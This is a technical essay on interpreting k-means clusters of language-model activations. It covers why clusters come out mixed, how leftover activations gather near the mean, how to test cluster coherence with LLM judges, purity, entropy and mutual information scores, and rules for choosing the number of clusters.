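The case with K at 5 also helps explain why some clusters are clean and others mixed. Two of the many ways to put ten colours into five clusters are to make five pairs, or to give four colours a cluster each and put the other six together. In this example, both groupings have an inertia of exactly 16.45 per activation. K-means does not favour spreading the mixing evenly, so a map can have many clusters that are easy to name and one that contains everything else.

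Mixing can also arise when no single feature dominates. Suppose the features for French, legal and list are equally strong, and some activations come from French legal prose, some from French lists and some from legal lists. Any two of these groups share a feature, so they are close together and k-means may well put all three in one cluster. The members of that cluster would have no feature common to all of them, so no single description would fit.

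#### The colour-pair experiment

Rumbelow tested the idea on Gemma-2-2B with 300 short prompts such as "40 (blue) red". Each had a number from 0 to 99, a colour in brackets and a different final colour. There were 50 prompts for each of the six ordered pairs of red, blue and yellow. Rumbelow took the final token's activation at layer 12 for each prompt and grouped these activations at several levels of detail.

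The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree. It is 1 for an exact match and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Regions | Agreement with colour pairs | Agreement with final colour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With three regions, the method sorted the prompts perfectly by their final colour, regardless of the colour in brackets. Any perfect sort by final colour would score 0.57 against the colour pairs, as this one did. With seven regions, the method recovered the six pairs almost exactly, and with 29 it divided them further. It did not group the prompts by the colour in brackets alone at any of these settings.

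A second version of the experiment, with 200 prompts, never used yellow as the final colour. The coarse setting gave two regions, one for red and one for blue, and the fine setting gave four, one for each pair. Yellow affected the finer division but had no region of its own.

A single label lost the information about the colour in brackets, but a list of distances to all the regions would have preserved it. In the version with three regions, the nearest region always matched the final colour, the second-nearest matched the colour in brackets, and the third matched the colour that was absent.

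Unlike k-means, Rumbelow's method starts a new region whenever an activation is too far from all the existing ones, and it never moves a region's reference point. The exact scores and the order of the splits might therefore be different for k-means. But k-means also assigns each activation to one nearest point by total distance, so the effect of doing this carries over. K-means would also be sensitive to how common each pair was. The experiment used each pair equally often, but if one had been much more frequent than the others, k-means might have split that pair by number before it separated the rare ones.

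The prompts are also simpler than ordinary text. Rumbelow measured the activation at the final colour, and the colour in brackets can affect that activation only through attention, so it isn't surprising that the final colour had the larger effect. In a higher layer, a prediction about the next token might have had the largest effect instead.

#### Evidence from larger models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) offers a less artificial case. It examined OLMo-2 7B's activations on statements about six moral categories, including care, fairness and loyalty. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations, detected each category with near-perfect accuracy. But the clusters produced by k-means and another clustering method had almost no relation to the categories. The highest adjusted mutual information at any layer was 0.032, on a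 scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The paper concludes that the categories exist as directions but are not the main way the activations vary.

That fits the account of dominant features, though the comparison somewhat favors the probes. Each probe had to distinguish statements in one category from matched neutral statements, which may be easier than distinguishing the six categories from each other. The study also used an automatic method to choose K from the range 2 to 8, so there may have been too few clusters to separate six categories.

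*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similarly weak match in the considerably larger gpt-oss-20b. It averaged the layer-15 activations over each sentence of the model's reasoning and ran k-means with K = 12. Across 20,366 sentences, the clusters had a normalised mutual information of 0.131 with labels for what each sentence was doing, such as solving a problem or reading the environment. The clusters did differ in what their sentences were doing, but something else must account for most of the grouping.

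More clusters would not always make a weak feature visible. Rumbelow gives the example of a grammatical role that always occurs together with a stronger feature for the word itself. Enough clusters would separate the roles within each word, but someone reading one of these clusters would see the same word throughout and name the cluster after it. The Qwen study found a related problem when it split a cluster of verbs in two and "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared in both halves. The split may have followed some feature other than the word, but it did not produce two meaningful classes.

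### Leftover activations gather near the mean

An activation that contains no strong feature still has to go somewhere. After centring, the squared distance from an activation $x$ to the centroid $\mu_k$ is

$$\lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\, x \cdot \mu_k + \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 .$$

K-means assigns each mean-centered activation x to the cluster whose centroid c gives the smallest squared distance, ‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·c + ‖c‖². The first term, ‖x‖², is the same for every cluster. The second, −2x·c, is close to zero if the activation has little in common with the centroid. When that is true of all the centroids, only the third term, ‖c‖², matters, and the activation joins the cluster whose centroid is closest to the overall mean.

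K-means can put weak activations of many different features into one cluster, because a short activation can be closer to a short centroid than to the long centroid it points towards. For example, suppose that most centroids have length 5 and one has length 1, all at right angles to each other. An activation of length 2 that points exactly towards one of the long centroids is at squared distance 9 from it but only 5 from the short one, so it joins the short centroid's cluster. It would need a length of more than 2.4 to join the cluster it points towards.

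Strong features can also end up in the short centroid's cluster if they are too rare to have a centroid of their own. An activation of length 10 at right angles to all the centroids is at squared distance 125 from the long ones and 101 from the short one, so k-means assigns it to the short one. This could produce a cluster like the invented number 137, whose members are unlike every other centroid but need not resemble each other.

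A mixed cluster tends to persist because its members point in many directions and largely cancel out when k-means averages them, which keeps the centroid short. For example, the mean of 10,000 vectors of length 2 in random directions has a length of about 0.02.

Rumbelow saw an extreme version of this when grouping activations one at a time and updating each region's mean after each addition. Huge regions often formed, moved towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the remaining activations. K-means has some protection against this, because a huge cluster has high inertia and splitting it may reduce total inertia more than splitting a smaller one. But if the leftovers vary equally in all 512 directions, cutting them in half removes only about 0.12% of their inertia, and both halves are still mixed. A map might therefore have several leftover clusters rather than one.

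Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) found a similar effect in real activations when they studied nearest neighbours in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*. They explain that in high dimension, a point slightly closer to the mean than the rest can become a hub, meaning the nearest neighbour of many other points, while still being far from all of them. They took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections. They then compared the last-layer activations of the passages' final tokens in five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Pythia-6.9B. They counted a passage as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. The hubs they examined had neighbours with quite different meanings.

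A centroid near the mean should attract unrelated activations for the same reason. The evidence is indirect, because Nielsen and colleagues studied individual activations rather than centroids and did not run k-means. How many activations in a small model are leftovers is also unclear. In the study of gpt-oss-20b, HDBSCAN left 77.1% of the sentences out of every cluster. This figure is only a hint, because it depends on the algorithm's settings and a sentence outside every dense region may still contain strong features. K-means, however, had to place each of those sentences in one of its 12 clusters.

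Normalising the activations changes where the leftovers go but does not remove them. Once every activation has length 1, the weak ones no longer lie near the mean, and spherical k-means assigns those with noisy directions to clusters more or less at random. *K-Means for Noise-Insensitive Multi-Dimensional Feature Learning* (2022) describes this problem in images, where background pixels with random angles spread across the clusters and distort their centroids. Its remedy is to give stronger signals more weight when computing each centroid.

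Normalising the activations could therefore replace a few badly mixed clusters with a little noise in every cluster. If a fifth of the activations were leftovers and they spread evenly across the clusters, average cluster purity would be at most about 80%, however clear each cluster's main content was. A researcher who has kept the original lengths can look for the leftovers among the shortest activations in each cluster.

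## How can one tell whether a cluster is really mixed?

Researchers usually judge a cluster by reading a few of its members, and the result can depend on which members they choose. Reading only the members nearest the centroid, which seem the most typical, can make a mixed cluster look uniform. Activations close to one point are also close to each other, so these members tend to be alike even when the rest of the cluster is not.

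If commas make up 45% of the invented cluster 137, the twenty members nearest the centroid may still all be commas. Twenty members drawn at random from the whole cluster would all be commas only about once in 8.6 million samples. Random sampling can also reveal smaller groups. If brackets make up 10% of a cluster, twenty random members have an 88% chance of including at least one. If brackets make up 5%, the chance falls to 64%, and a researcher needs 59 members to raise it to 95%.

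### The decoy test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

The 2026 study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that found several clusters for the word "in" shows how much the choice of members matters. Its text came from 50,000 documents in the Pile, each cut off at 512 tokens. The researcher saved the layer-20 activations at every position except the first in each document, nearly 25 million in all. After centring them and scaling each to length 1, the researcher used a random million to build the tree described earlier, which goes from 64 clusters to 2,048, and then assigned every activation to the nearest of the 2,048 centroids.

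The researcher named clusters by reading examples in Motio, a browsing tool built for the study, which ranks each cluster's examples by closeness to its centroid. The 64-cluster level included separate clusters for adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical text and drug codes. The noun cluster split into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Motio can also search for consecutive tokens that fall into a chosen series of clusters. One series started with a cluster for "was" and "were", followed by one of two verb clusters, about construction or inauguration, and then one of three clusters, for "in", "by" or "to". All six combinations returned coherent phrases.

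To measure coherence, the researcher used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge and gave it two sets of twenty snippets. Each snippet was a marked token with up to 25 tokens of text on either side. One set held the twenty top-ranked examples from a single cluster, and the decoy set held one example from each of twenty other clusters. The judge had to pick the set that came from one cluster, so guessing would be right half the time. Over 500 trials per setting, the judge was right about 97% of the time, and it was already nearly perfect at 64 clusters. For features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer, it was right about 79% of the time.

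These two figures come from very different samples. At the level of 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 examples, so the judge saw the 0.01% nearest the centroid. The sparse autoencoder had 65,536 features with about 39 examples each, so the judge saw roughly half of them, including many where the feature was barely active. The researcher suggests that this is why the autoencoder scored lower. Giving each feature as many examples as a cluster had would take more than 10 billion examples.

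The decoy was also easy to reject because its twenty snippets came from twenty different clusters. A set of ten commas and ten closing brackets would look orderly by comparison, so a cluster with a purity of 50% could pass almost every time. The 97% result is good evidence that the centres of these clusters are coherent, but it provides very little evidence about the other 99.99% of the members.

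### A version with randomly drawn members

A better test draws examples from the whole cluster and uses a harder question. Paulo and Belrose (2025) provide a template in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They studied sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs of SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model. For each feature, they showed a judge four snippets where it was active and one intruder where it was not, and asked which was the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They divided each feature's active examples into ten equal groups by activation strength and drew the four active snippets for each trial from one randomly chosen group.

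Human judges found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% of the time when the snippets came from the groups with the highest activation. The strongest examples made the features look more coherent than they were overall. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the features correlated with the human scores at about 0.85 but tended to be lower. The small Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, so a weak judge could make a clean cluster look mixed.

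For k-means, distance from the centroid can replace activation strength. The researcher draws four members at random from the whole cluster, adds one member of another cluster, and marks the relevant token in each. Sorting the cluster's members into ten groups by distance and repeating the test within each group would show how far from the centroid the members still have related content. *DECODE* (2026) takes a similar precaution with sparse autoencoders, sampling twenty examples per feature across the range of activation strengths rather than only from the strongest.

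If all four cluster members in an intruder test come from one article, the judge can spot the intruder by its topic, so each snippet should come from a different document. The intruder's surrounding text may also contain tokens that belong to the cluster under test. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applied the intruder test to a protein model, found this problem in 5.8% of 5,640 trials, including 22 of the 24 trials for one feature. Intruders from a neighbouring cluster make the test harder than intruders from a distant one, so the researcher should choose intruders by a fixed rule and report that rule.

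The score measures purity only indirectly. An ideal judge would always recognise a snippet's type and pick at random among the snippets whose type appears only once. If the intruder's type never occurs in the cluster, this judge's expected scores are as follows.

| Types in the cluster | Purity | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| One type | 100% | 100% |
| 90% and 10% | 90% | 85% |
| 60%, 30% and 10% | 60% | 64% |
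| 50% and 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Every member different | close to 0% | 20% |

The evenly divided cluster scores higher than the purer one above it because the judge often sees two members of each type, which leaves the intruder as the only snippet without a partner. The intruder test is therefore good at finding clusters of leftovers but can miss a cluster that joins two clear groups. To catch that kind of cluster, the researcher can have a judge write one description from twenty random members, then count how many of another twenty fit it. The judge should also apply the description to members of other clusters, because a description as vague as "a word or punctuation mark" would fit everything.

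Paulo and Belrose avoid written descriptions because they think people can recognise some patterns they can't put into words. This is a fair objection when judging whether a feature is interpretable, but a weaker one when judging whether a cluster is mixed, because a mixed cluster is by definition one that no single description fits.

### Purity, entropy and mutual information

If the members have labels, arithmetic can replace the judge. The labels might be the source of each document, the part of speech of each token, or categories that a person assigns by hand. For a cluster in which a share $p_j$ of the members has label $j$, the purity is the largest $p_j$ and the entropy is

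$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j .$$

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone would be about the label of a random member. It is 0 when all members share a label and 1 when two labels are equally common. For a cluster split 60/30/10, the purity is 0.6 and the entropy is

$$0.6 \times 0.74 + 0.3 \times 1.74 + 0.1 \times 3.32 = 1.30 \text{ bits}.$$

That is about as much uncertainty as two and a half equally common labels would give. Unlike purity, entropy depends on how the minority labels are distributed. A cluster that joins two groups in a 60/40 split also has a purity of 0.6, but its entropy is 0.97 bits. A cluster with one main group at 60% and forty stray labels at 1% each has the same purity, but its entropy is 3.10 bits.

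The average purity of a map can weight every cluster equally or every activation equally, and the two results can differ greatly. If a map has 99 perfectly pure clusters of 100 activations each and one cluster of 10,000 activations with a purity of 0.3, weighting clusters equally gives an average of 0.99, while weighting activations equally gives 0.65. The second average better describes where the activations ended up. A list of every cluster's purity is better still, because it shows the large mixed cluster.

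Neither purity nor entropy shows whether the clusters tell us anything about the labels. If 60% of all the text is fiction, a random group of activations will have a purity of about 0.6. Mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty that Voita and colleagues measured for tokens, corrects for this. With $U$ for the cluster and $V$ for the label, it is

$$I(U,V) = H(V) - H(V \mid U) ,$$

where $H(V)$ is the entropy of the labels in the whole collection and $H(V \mid U)$ is the average entropy within clusters, weighted by their size. Normalised mutual information puts this on a scale from 0 to 1. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses a common version:

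$$\mathrm{NMI}(U,V) = \frac{I(U,V)}{\sqrt{H(U)\,H(V)}} .$$

Consider a map of 300 activations in which each of three labels is equally common.

| | Fiction | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Cluster 2 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Cluster 3 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

The uncertainty about a label is 1.58 bits without the clusters and 1.30 bits within each cluster, so the mutual information is 0.29 bits and the normalised score is 0.18. The normalised score can therefore look very low even when every cluster has a purity of 0.6. Scores on different scales aren't directly comparable, even for the same clusters. For example, *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* reports one k-means result for Pythia-410M with a normalised mutual information of 46% and an adjusted Rand index of 25%.

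Small clusters inflate these scores. If every activation had its own cluster, purity would be perfect and the map would be useless. Adjusted mutual information subtracts the score expected by chance for clusters of the same sizes. One can also measure completeness, which is high when members of one class stay together. The V-measure combines completeness with homogeneity, the degree to which each cluster holds only one class. But *Revisiting Lexicon Evaluation in Unsupervised Word Discovery* (2026) notes that the V-measure fails the "rag bag" requirement, which is that adding a stray item to a clean cluster should lower the score more than adding it to an already disordered one. This matters for k-means maps, where a few leftover clusters may absorb most of the disorder, and it is another reason to look at clusters one by one.

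Some scores need no labels. The silhouette score, for example, compares each activation's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. But it measures separation, and a well-separated cluster can still contain unrelated text.

### What happens when the labels are known

Several studies have clustered activations from text with known labels. Agreement between the clusters and the labels ranges from almost perfect to very weak, partly because the labels describe different properties of the text.

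Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, report some of the highest scores. They first trained a six-layer model with the GPT-2 design on 50 artificial tasks, each with many differently worded instructions. K-means on the activations at the last input token recovered the tasks increasingly well as training went on. They then tried larger models on 8,800 natural-language instructions in three categories: knowledge, linguistics and translation. The adjusted mutual information between the clusters and these categories was 0.87 for LLaMA-7B and 0.67 for GPT-J-6B. These are best-case figures, because they reported only the best-scoring layer and sometimes applied t-SNE, which tends to pull groups apart, when it improved the clustering.

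Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) report much lower scores in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*. They gave seven models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-2B, 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 28 emotions. They instructed the models to identify the emotion and clustered the activations at the final position with K = 28. Even at each model's best layer, the adjusted mutual information was between 0.17 and 0.21.

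By these labels, nearly every cluster would count as mixed, but comments with similar labels shared a cluster more often. Two comments with the same label landed in the same cluster 14% to 18% of the time. The rate was 5% to 6% for different emotions from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, and about 3% for emotions from different families. Fear and nervousness were one of the three most frequently combined pairs in every model. A cluster that contains both has low purity by the detailed labels, but a reader could call it "fear" and consider it clean.

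The activations also held finer information than the clusters did. Linear probes trained on the same activations predicted the 28 labels with a macro F1 score of 0.36 to 0.40, an average accuracy measure that gives rare labels equal weight. As with the moral categories in OLMo-2 7B, a low clustering score does not show that the model lacks the distinction. Some of the mismatch between clusters and labels may also come from the labels, because human annotators often disagreed about nervousness.

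The score also depended on how the activations were prepared. In Llama-3.2-1B, the adjusted mutual information was 0.17 when the prompt included an instruction to identify the emotion and 0.11 when it contained only the comment. It fell to 0.05 when Iyer and colleagues kept the instruction but averaged the activations over the comment. Researchers who map ordinary text give no such instruction, so emotions would probably be even less visible in their maps.

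Labels based on a text's source can be too crude to show whether a cluster is mixed. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, clustered 10,000 sentences from film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They used a Gaussian mixture, a relative of k-means that allows partial membership. With BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, many of the apparent errors made sense. A subtitle about a "high priest" went to the Koran cluster, and a legal text about viruses went to the medical one. The software cluster included 597 sentences from other sources, 340 of which contained numbers. A purity score counts all of these as mistakes, so someone should read a sample of the mismatches before calling the cluster mixed.

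The evidence for GPT-2 small is weaker. In *LACE*, Tathe (2026) clustered 600 scientific, news and dialogue samples at each of the model's 12 layers. Purity was high in the early layers, fell to 0.67 in the middle ones, and recovered later. Tathe attributes this to early layers separating the domains by vocabulary and late layers separating them by meaning. However, the method starts a new cluster when a sample is too far from the existing ones, so the number of clusters may have differed between layers, and having more clusters tends to raise purity by itself. Tathe also averaged activations over whole passages, so the results provide little evidence about clusters of single tokens.

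When researchers use labels to name clusters, they should test the names on new data. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, using three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They added a vector to the activation at one of ten token positions, ran k-means on the activations at the final position of the prompt, and used one set of trials to match the clusters to the ten positions. On a separate set of trials, the matching was far more accurate after a certain layer than just before it. A lucky assignment of names could not have produced this result, because the second set was not used for the matching.

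### Shuffled labels, word counts and untrained models

A purity score means little without a baseline. The simplest way to get one is to shuffle the labels among the activations many times, keeping the clusters fixed, and recalculate the purity each time. This gives the range of scores that chance can produce. With two equally common labels, the average purity after shuffling is 69% for clusters of five members and 53% for clusters of 200. A purity of 70% would therefore be strong evidence of structure in clusters of 200, but unremarkable in clusters of five.

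Iyer and colleagues used a version of this control, randomly reassigning emotions to families of the same sizes 10,000 times. In every model, emotions in the same real family shared clusters significantly more than emotions in the same shuffled family. On a map of single tokens, the researcher should shuffle the labels of whole documents whenever all tokens in a document share a label. Tokens from one document resemble each other for many reasons, so shuffling their labels separately would underestimate how well clusters match labels by chance.

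To test whether a cluster reflects anything beyond the words in the text, the researcher can cluster the same passages by their word counts, or by averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore context. Shuffling cannot test this. Aharoni and Goldberg made both comparisons, using LDA, a standard topic model based on word counts, and word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector. The table shows purity as a percentage, where putting everything in one cluster would score 20. "PCA" means they first reduced the vectors to their main principal components.

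| Method | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 15 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 24 | 27 | 31 |
| word2vec with PCA | 54 | 68 | 73 |
| GPT-2 with PCA | 70 | 85 | 83 |
| word2vec without PCA | 46 | 66 | 76 |
| GPT-2 without PCA | 38 | 39 | 41 |

With PCA, GPT-2's activations separated the sources 9 to 17 points better than the fixed word vectors, so most of the purity could be obtained from the words alone. Without PCA, GPT-2 did worse than word2vec. Clusters of the same activations can therefore look fairly clean or badly mixed depending on whether PCA is applied first.

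*Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on the Pile with a 200-million-parameter model. The study averaged either the model's final-layer activations or its input embeddings over each passage, then clustered the averages with k-means. Both methods gave clusters that were purer by data source than those from any of the separate text-embedding models tested. The averaged input embeddings contain no information about word order, so agreement with the data source is weak evidence that clusters reflect what the layers have computed.

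For clusters of single tokens, the corresponding control is to count how often each token appears in the cluster. If almost all of them are "in", the cluster's coherence could come from that word's embedding. Clusters that separate "in" after a verb from "in" at the start of a sentence are more informative, because the token alone cannot explain the difference.

An untrained model provides a stricter comparison. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, the predictions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap was wider for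 small models such as Pythia-70M, whose random copies scored relatively low.

The random models probably score well because they still receive structured text. Each token has a consistent embedding, and random layers preserve much of that consistency. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the scores fell to near chance. Features in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few at every layer, while features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the tokens that activated each feature.

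In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the features. A method can therefore produce readable examples and a good reconstruction while missing most of the features it was supposed to find.

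Neither group tested k-means, but the same problem very likely affects it. Even in a model with random weights, every comma has the same embedding, so k-means should put many commas together in a clean cluster. That cluster would not be evidence of anything the model had learned. The control is easy to run for the Pythia models because their developers published the weights from before training. A researcher can cluster the activations of the untrained and trained models, using the same text and K, and compare both purity and the entropy of the tokens in each cluster. The best candidates for learned structure are clusters that contain many different tokens, fit a single description, and have no counterpart in the untrained model.

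### Is a mixed cluster one group to the model?

A cluster that looks mixed to a reader might still be a single group in the model's computations, for example if its tokens differ but all lead to the same prediction. The researcher should therefore compare the model's predictions after each member before calling the cluster mixed. If the predictions agree, they can be used to describe the cluster, for example as "places where a number comes next".

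Predictions cover only the next token, while an activation can also affect later ones. A more direct approach is to change the activation and watch the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did this with Qwen2 and OLMo models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations $A$ and $B$ at the last tokens of two prompts, after the first layer, and moved in small steps from one to the other. At each step they inserted the intermediate vector into the first prompt and measured how far the model's final-layer activation had moved:

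$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert ,$$

where $F$ is the rest of the model's computation and $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

For pairs of prompts with different meanings, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output of Qwen2-0.5B changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which small changes to an activation have little effect, separated by sharp boundaries. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights had none. Results were similar in GPT and Pythia models, but not in Gemma.

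A researcher can test whether a cluster is mixed by drawing pairs of members at random, moving gradually from one activation to the other, and looking for a jump in the model's output. In cluster 137, a jump between commas and brackets but none between two commas would indicate that the model treats commas and brackets as different groups. A smooth path is harder to interpret, since random models produce smooth paths between any two activations. A jump is unimportant if the outputs at the two ends are almost the same.

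The test is also complicated by the fact that most clusters contain members from unrelated texts, because later layers still attend to the text around the inserted activation. Inserting a bracket's activation from Python code into a romantic novel will not reproduce the model's behaviour on the code. Janiak and colleagues worked mainly after the first layer, with only preliminary results for later ones, so a map of a middle layer would need its own check. The Gemma exception means the test may not work on Gemma-2-2B. No one appears to have compared stable regions with k-means clusters directly.

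In the Qwen study, the researcher instead stopped a prompt at some token and replaced that token's layer 20 activation with a point in the direction of a chosen centroid from the overall mean, keeping the original distance from the mean. The model then continued the text.

In the first example, the prompt ended in "import java", and the model normally named a standard Java package next. The chosen cluster contained the token "org" in Java import lines. After the replacement, the model continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", as if the prompt had ended in "org". In the second example, the prompt ended in "was", and the cluster contained full stops at the ends of sentences. After the replacement, the model wrote a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

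Both results show that a centroid can be used as an activation, even though it is an average that the model may never have produced. They show little about clusters in general, because the study describes only these two cases and gives no success rate or comparison with random directions. Both clusters also came from the finest level of the tree and represented one token in one role, so there was no reason to suspect that they were mixed. Shafran and colleagues have also steered models with centroids, but theirs came from a mixture model rather than k-means.

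Testing whether a cluster is mixed requires a different experiment. The researcher could replace each comma's activation in cluster 137 with the centroid of the whole cluster, then with the mean of the cluster's commas alone, and measure how much each replacement worsens the model's predictions. Repeating this for the brackets and for "her" would show whether the differences between the three types affect the model's predictions. Dividing any cluster produces smaller groups whose means are closer to their members, so the researcher should also divide a clean cluster into three with k-means and measure the improvement there. If dividing cluster 137 by type helps much more than dividing the clean cluster, k-means has combined contents that the model uses differently. If it helps no more, the cluster may only look mixed to a human reader.

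## How many clusters should there be?

K-means returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, whether or not the activations form that many groups. Statisticians have proposed many rules for choosing the number of clusters, K, and most work when the data consist of a few separate groups. Activations have structure at several scales, such as topics, words within a topic, and uses of one word. On data like that, different rules can give values of K that differ by a factor of thousands.

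### Inertia always favours more clusters

The lowest achievable inertia never rises as K grows. Schubert (2022) proves this in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*. Suppose we add a centroid to the best division into K clusters, placing it at an activation that does not already coincide with its own centroid. That activation's squared distance falls to zero and the others can keep their old centroids, so the inertia falls. For the five points in the plane that illustrated Lloyd's algorithm, the lowest inertia is 86.8, 10, 4, 2 and 0 for K = 1 to 5. Choosing K by the lowest inertia would therefore give every activation its own cluster.

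In a real run, inertia can rise when K does, because Lloyd's algorithm sometimes stops at a poor clustering. The researcher then needs more restarts.

### The elbow

The elbow method is to plot inertia against K and choose the K where the curve bends from steep to shallow. The reasoning is that inertia should fall quickly while k-means is separating real groups and slowly once it starts splitting them. Schubert traces the method to a 1953 paper by Robert Thorndike, who doubted that the curves gave much support for any particular number.

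But the inertia curve bends even when the data has no groups. If points fill a square evenly, inertia falls roughly as 1/K, from 100 to 50, 33, 25 and 20, which looks like an elbow at three or four. The position of the bend also depends on how far the plot extends. A common automatic method draws a straight line between the ends of the curve and picks the K where the curve is furthest below it. For a 1/K curve, that is the square root of the largest K tried, so the method picks 10 if the plot stops at 100 and 100 if it stops at 10,000. Schubert tested a method of this kind, Kneedle, on evenly spread data. It chose 4 clusters when the largest K was 10 and 5 when it was 25.

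Shafran and colleagues used k-means as a baseline for their mixture model, so they provide an error curve for real activations. They replaced each of 10 million held-out activations from Wikipedia text with its nearest centroid and averaged the squared error over all coordinates.

| Model and layer | K = 1,000 | K = 8,000 | K = 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 1.530 | 1.265 | 1.104 |
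| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 7.629 | 6.622 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.066 |

Activations have different scales in different models and layers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, each doubling of K lowers the error by about 4.6% between 1,000 and 8,000 clusters and by about 5.1% between 8,000 and 32,000. The improvement per doubling does not slow down, so there is no clear elbow in this range. But these three values of K don't rule out an elbow below 1,000.

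The slow decline is what one would expect in a space of many dimensions. To make cells half as wide in $D$ dimensions takes $2^D$ times as many cells, and it cuts squared distances to a quarter. The error should therefore fall roughly as $K^{-2/D}$. Fitting this rule to the first and last figures for layer 18 gives

$$D = \frac{2 \ln 32}{\ln(7.629 / 5.966)} \approx 28 .$$

With an effective dimension $D$ of 28, halving the error would then take $2^{D/2} = 2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many clusters. Starting from 32,000 clusters, that is over 500 million, about five times the number of activations that Shafran and colleagues used to train each mixture model. This rough estimate is based on two error figures and is not one that Shafran and colleagues make. The rule assumes a smooth density, and the effective dimension is not a count of features. The same calculation gives an effective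 dimension of about 21 for layer 6 and about 26 for layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B.

Measuring the error on held-out text is not enough to choose K either. A centroid computed from $m$ activations partly fits the chance variation among them. If the true variance within the cluster is $v$, the average squared distance to the centroid is about $v(1 - 1/m)$ for those activations and $v(1 + 1/m)$ for new ones. The two differ by less than 1% with 244 members, but by a factor of three with two members. Held-out error must therefore rise eventually as K grows, but if the layer 18 trend continued, it would keep falling until clusters had about 13 members each, which for a million activations means a K of about 77,000.

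### The silhouette

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced the silhouette score, which compares two average distances. For activation $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster. Let $b(i)$ be its average distance to the members of another cluster, taking whichever cluster makes this smallest. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}} .$$

A score near 1 means the activation is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, a score near 0 means it lies between two clusters, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster. An activation alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The researcher averages the scores for each K and picks the K with the highest average.

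In the five-point example with two clusters, point C is 3.16 from both A and B, and 6.08 from both D and E. Its score is (6.08 − 3.16) / 6.08, or 0.48. A and B each score 0.72, and D and E each score 0.75.

| K | Lowest inertia | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.15 or 0.27 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

(Two divisions tie for the lowest inertia at K = 4.) Unlike inertia, the silhouette score can get worse when a cluster is split. With three clusters, C is alone in its cluster and scores 0, while A and B score only 0.37 because C's cluster is now close to them.

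Rousseeuw intended the silhouette score for compact, clearly separated clusters and warned about outliers. If seven points coincide and an eighth is far away, splitting them into two clusters gives an average score of 0.88, although the only structure is one stray point. First-token activations can have the same effect. If ordinary activations have length 1 and the first tokens form a fairly tight group 50 units away, separating the first tokens from the rest scores about 0.97. K = 2 would then almost certainly score highest, so researchers need to remove such outliers before using the silhouette.

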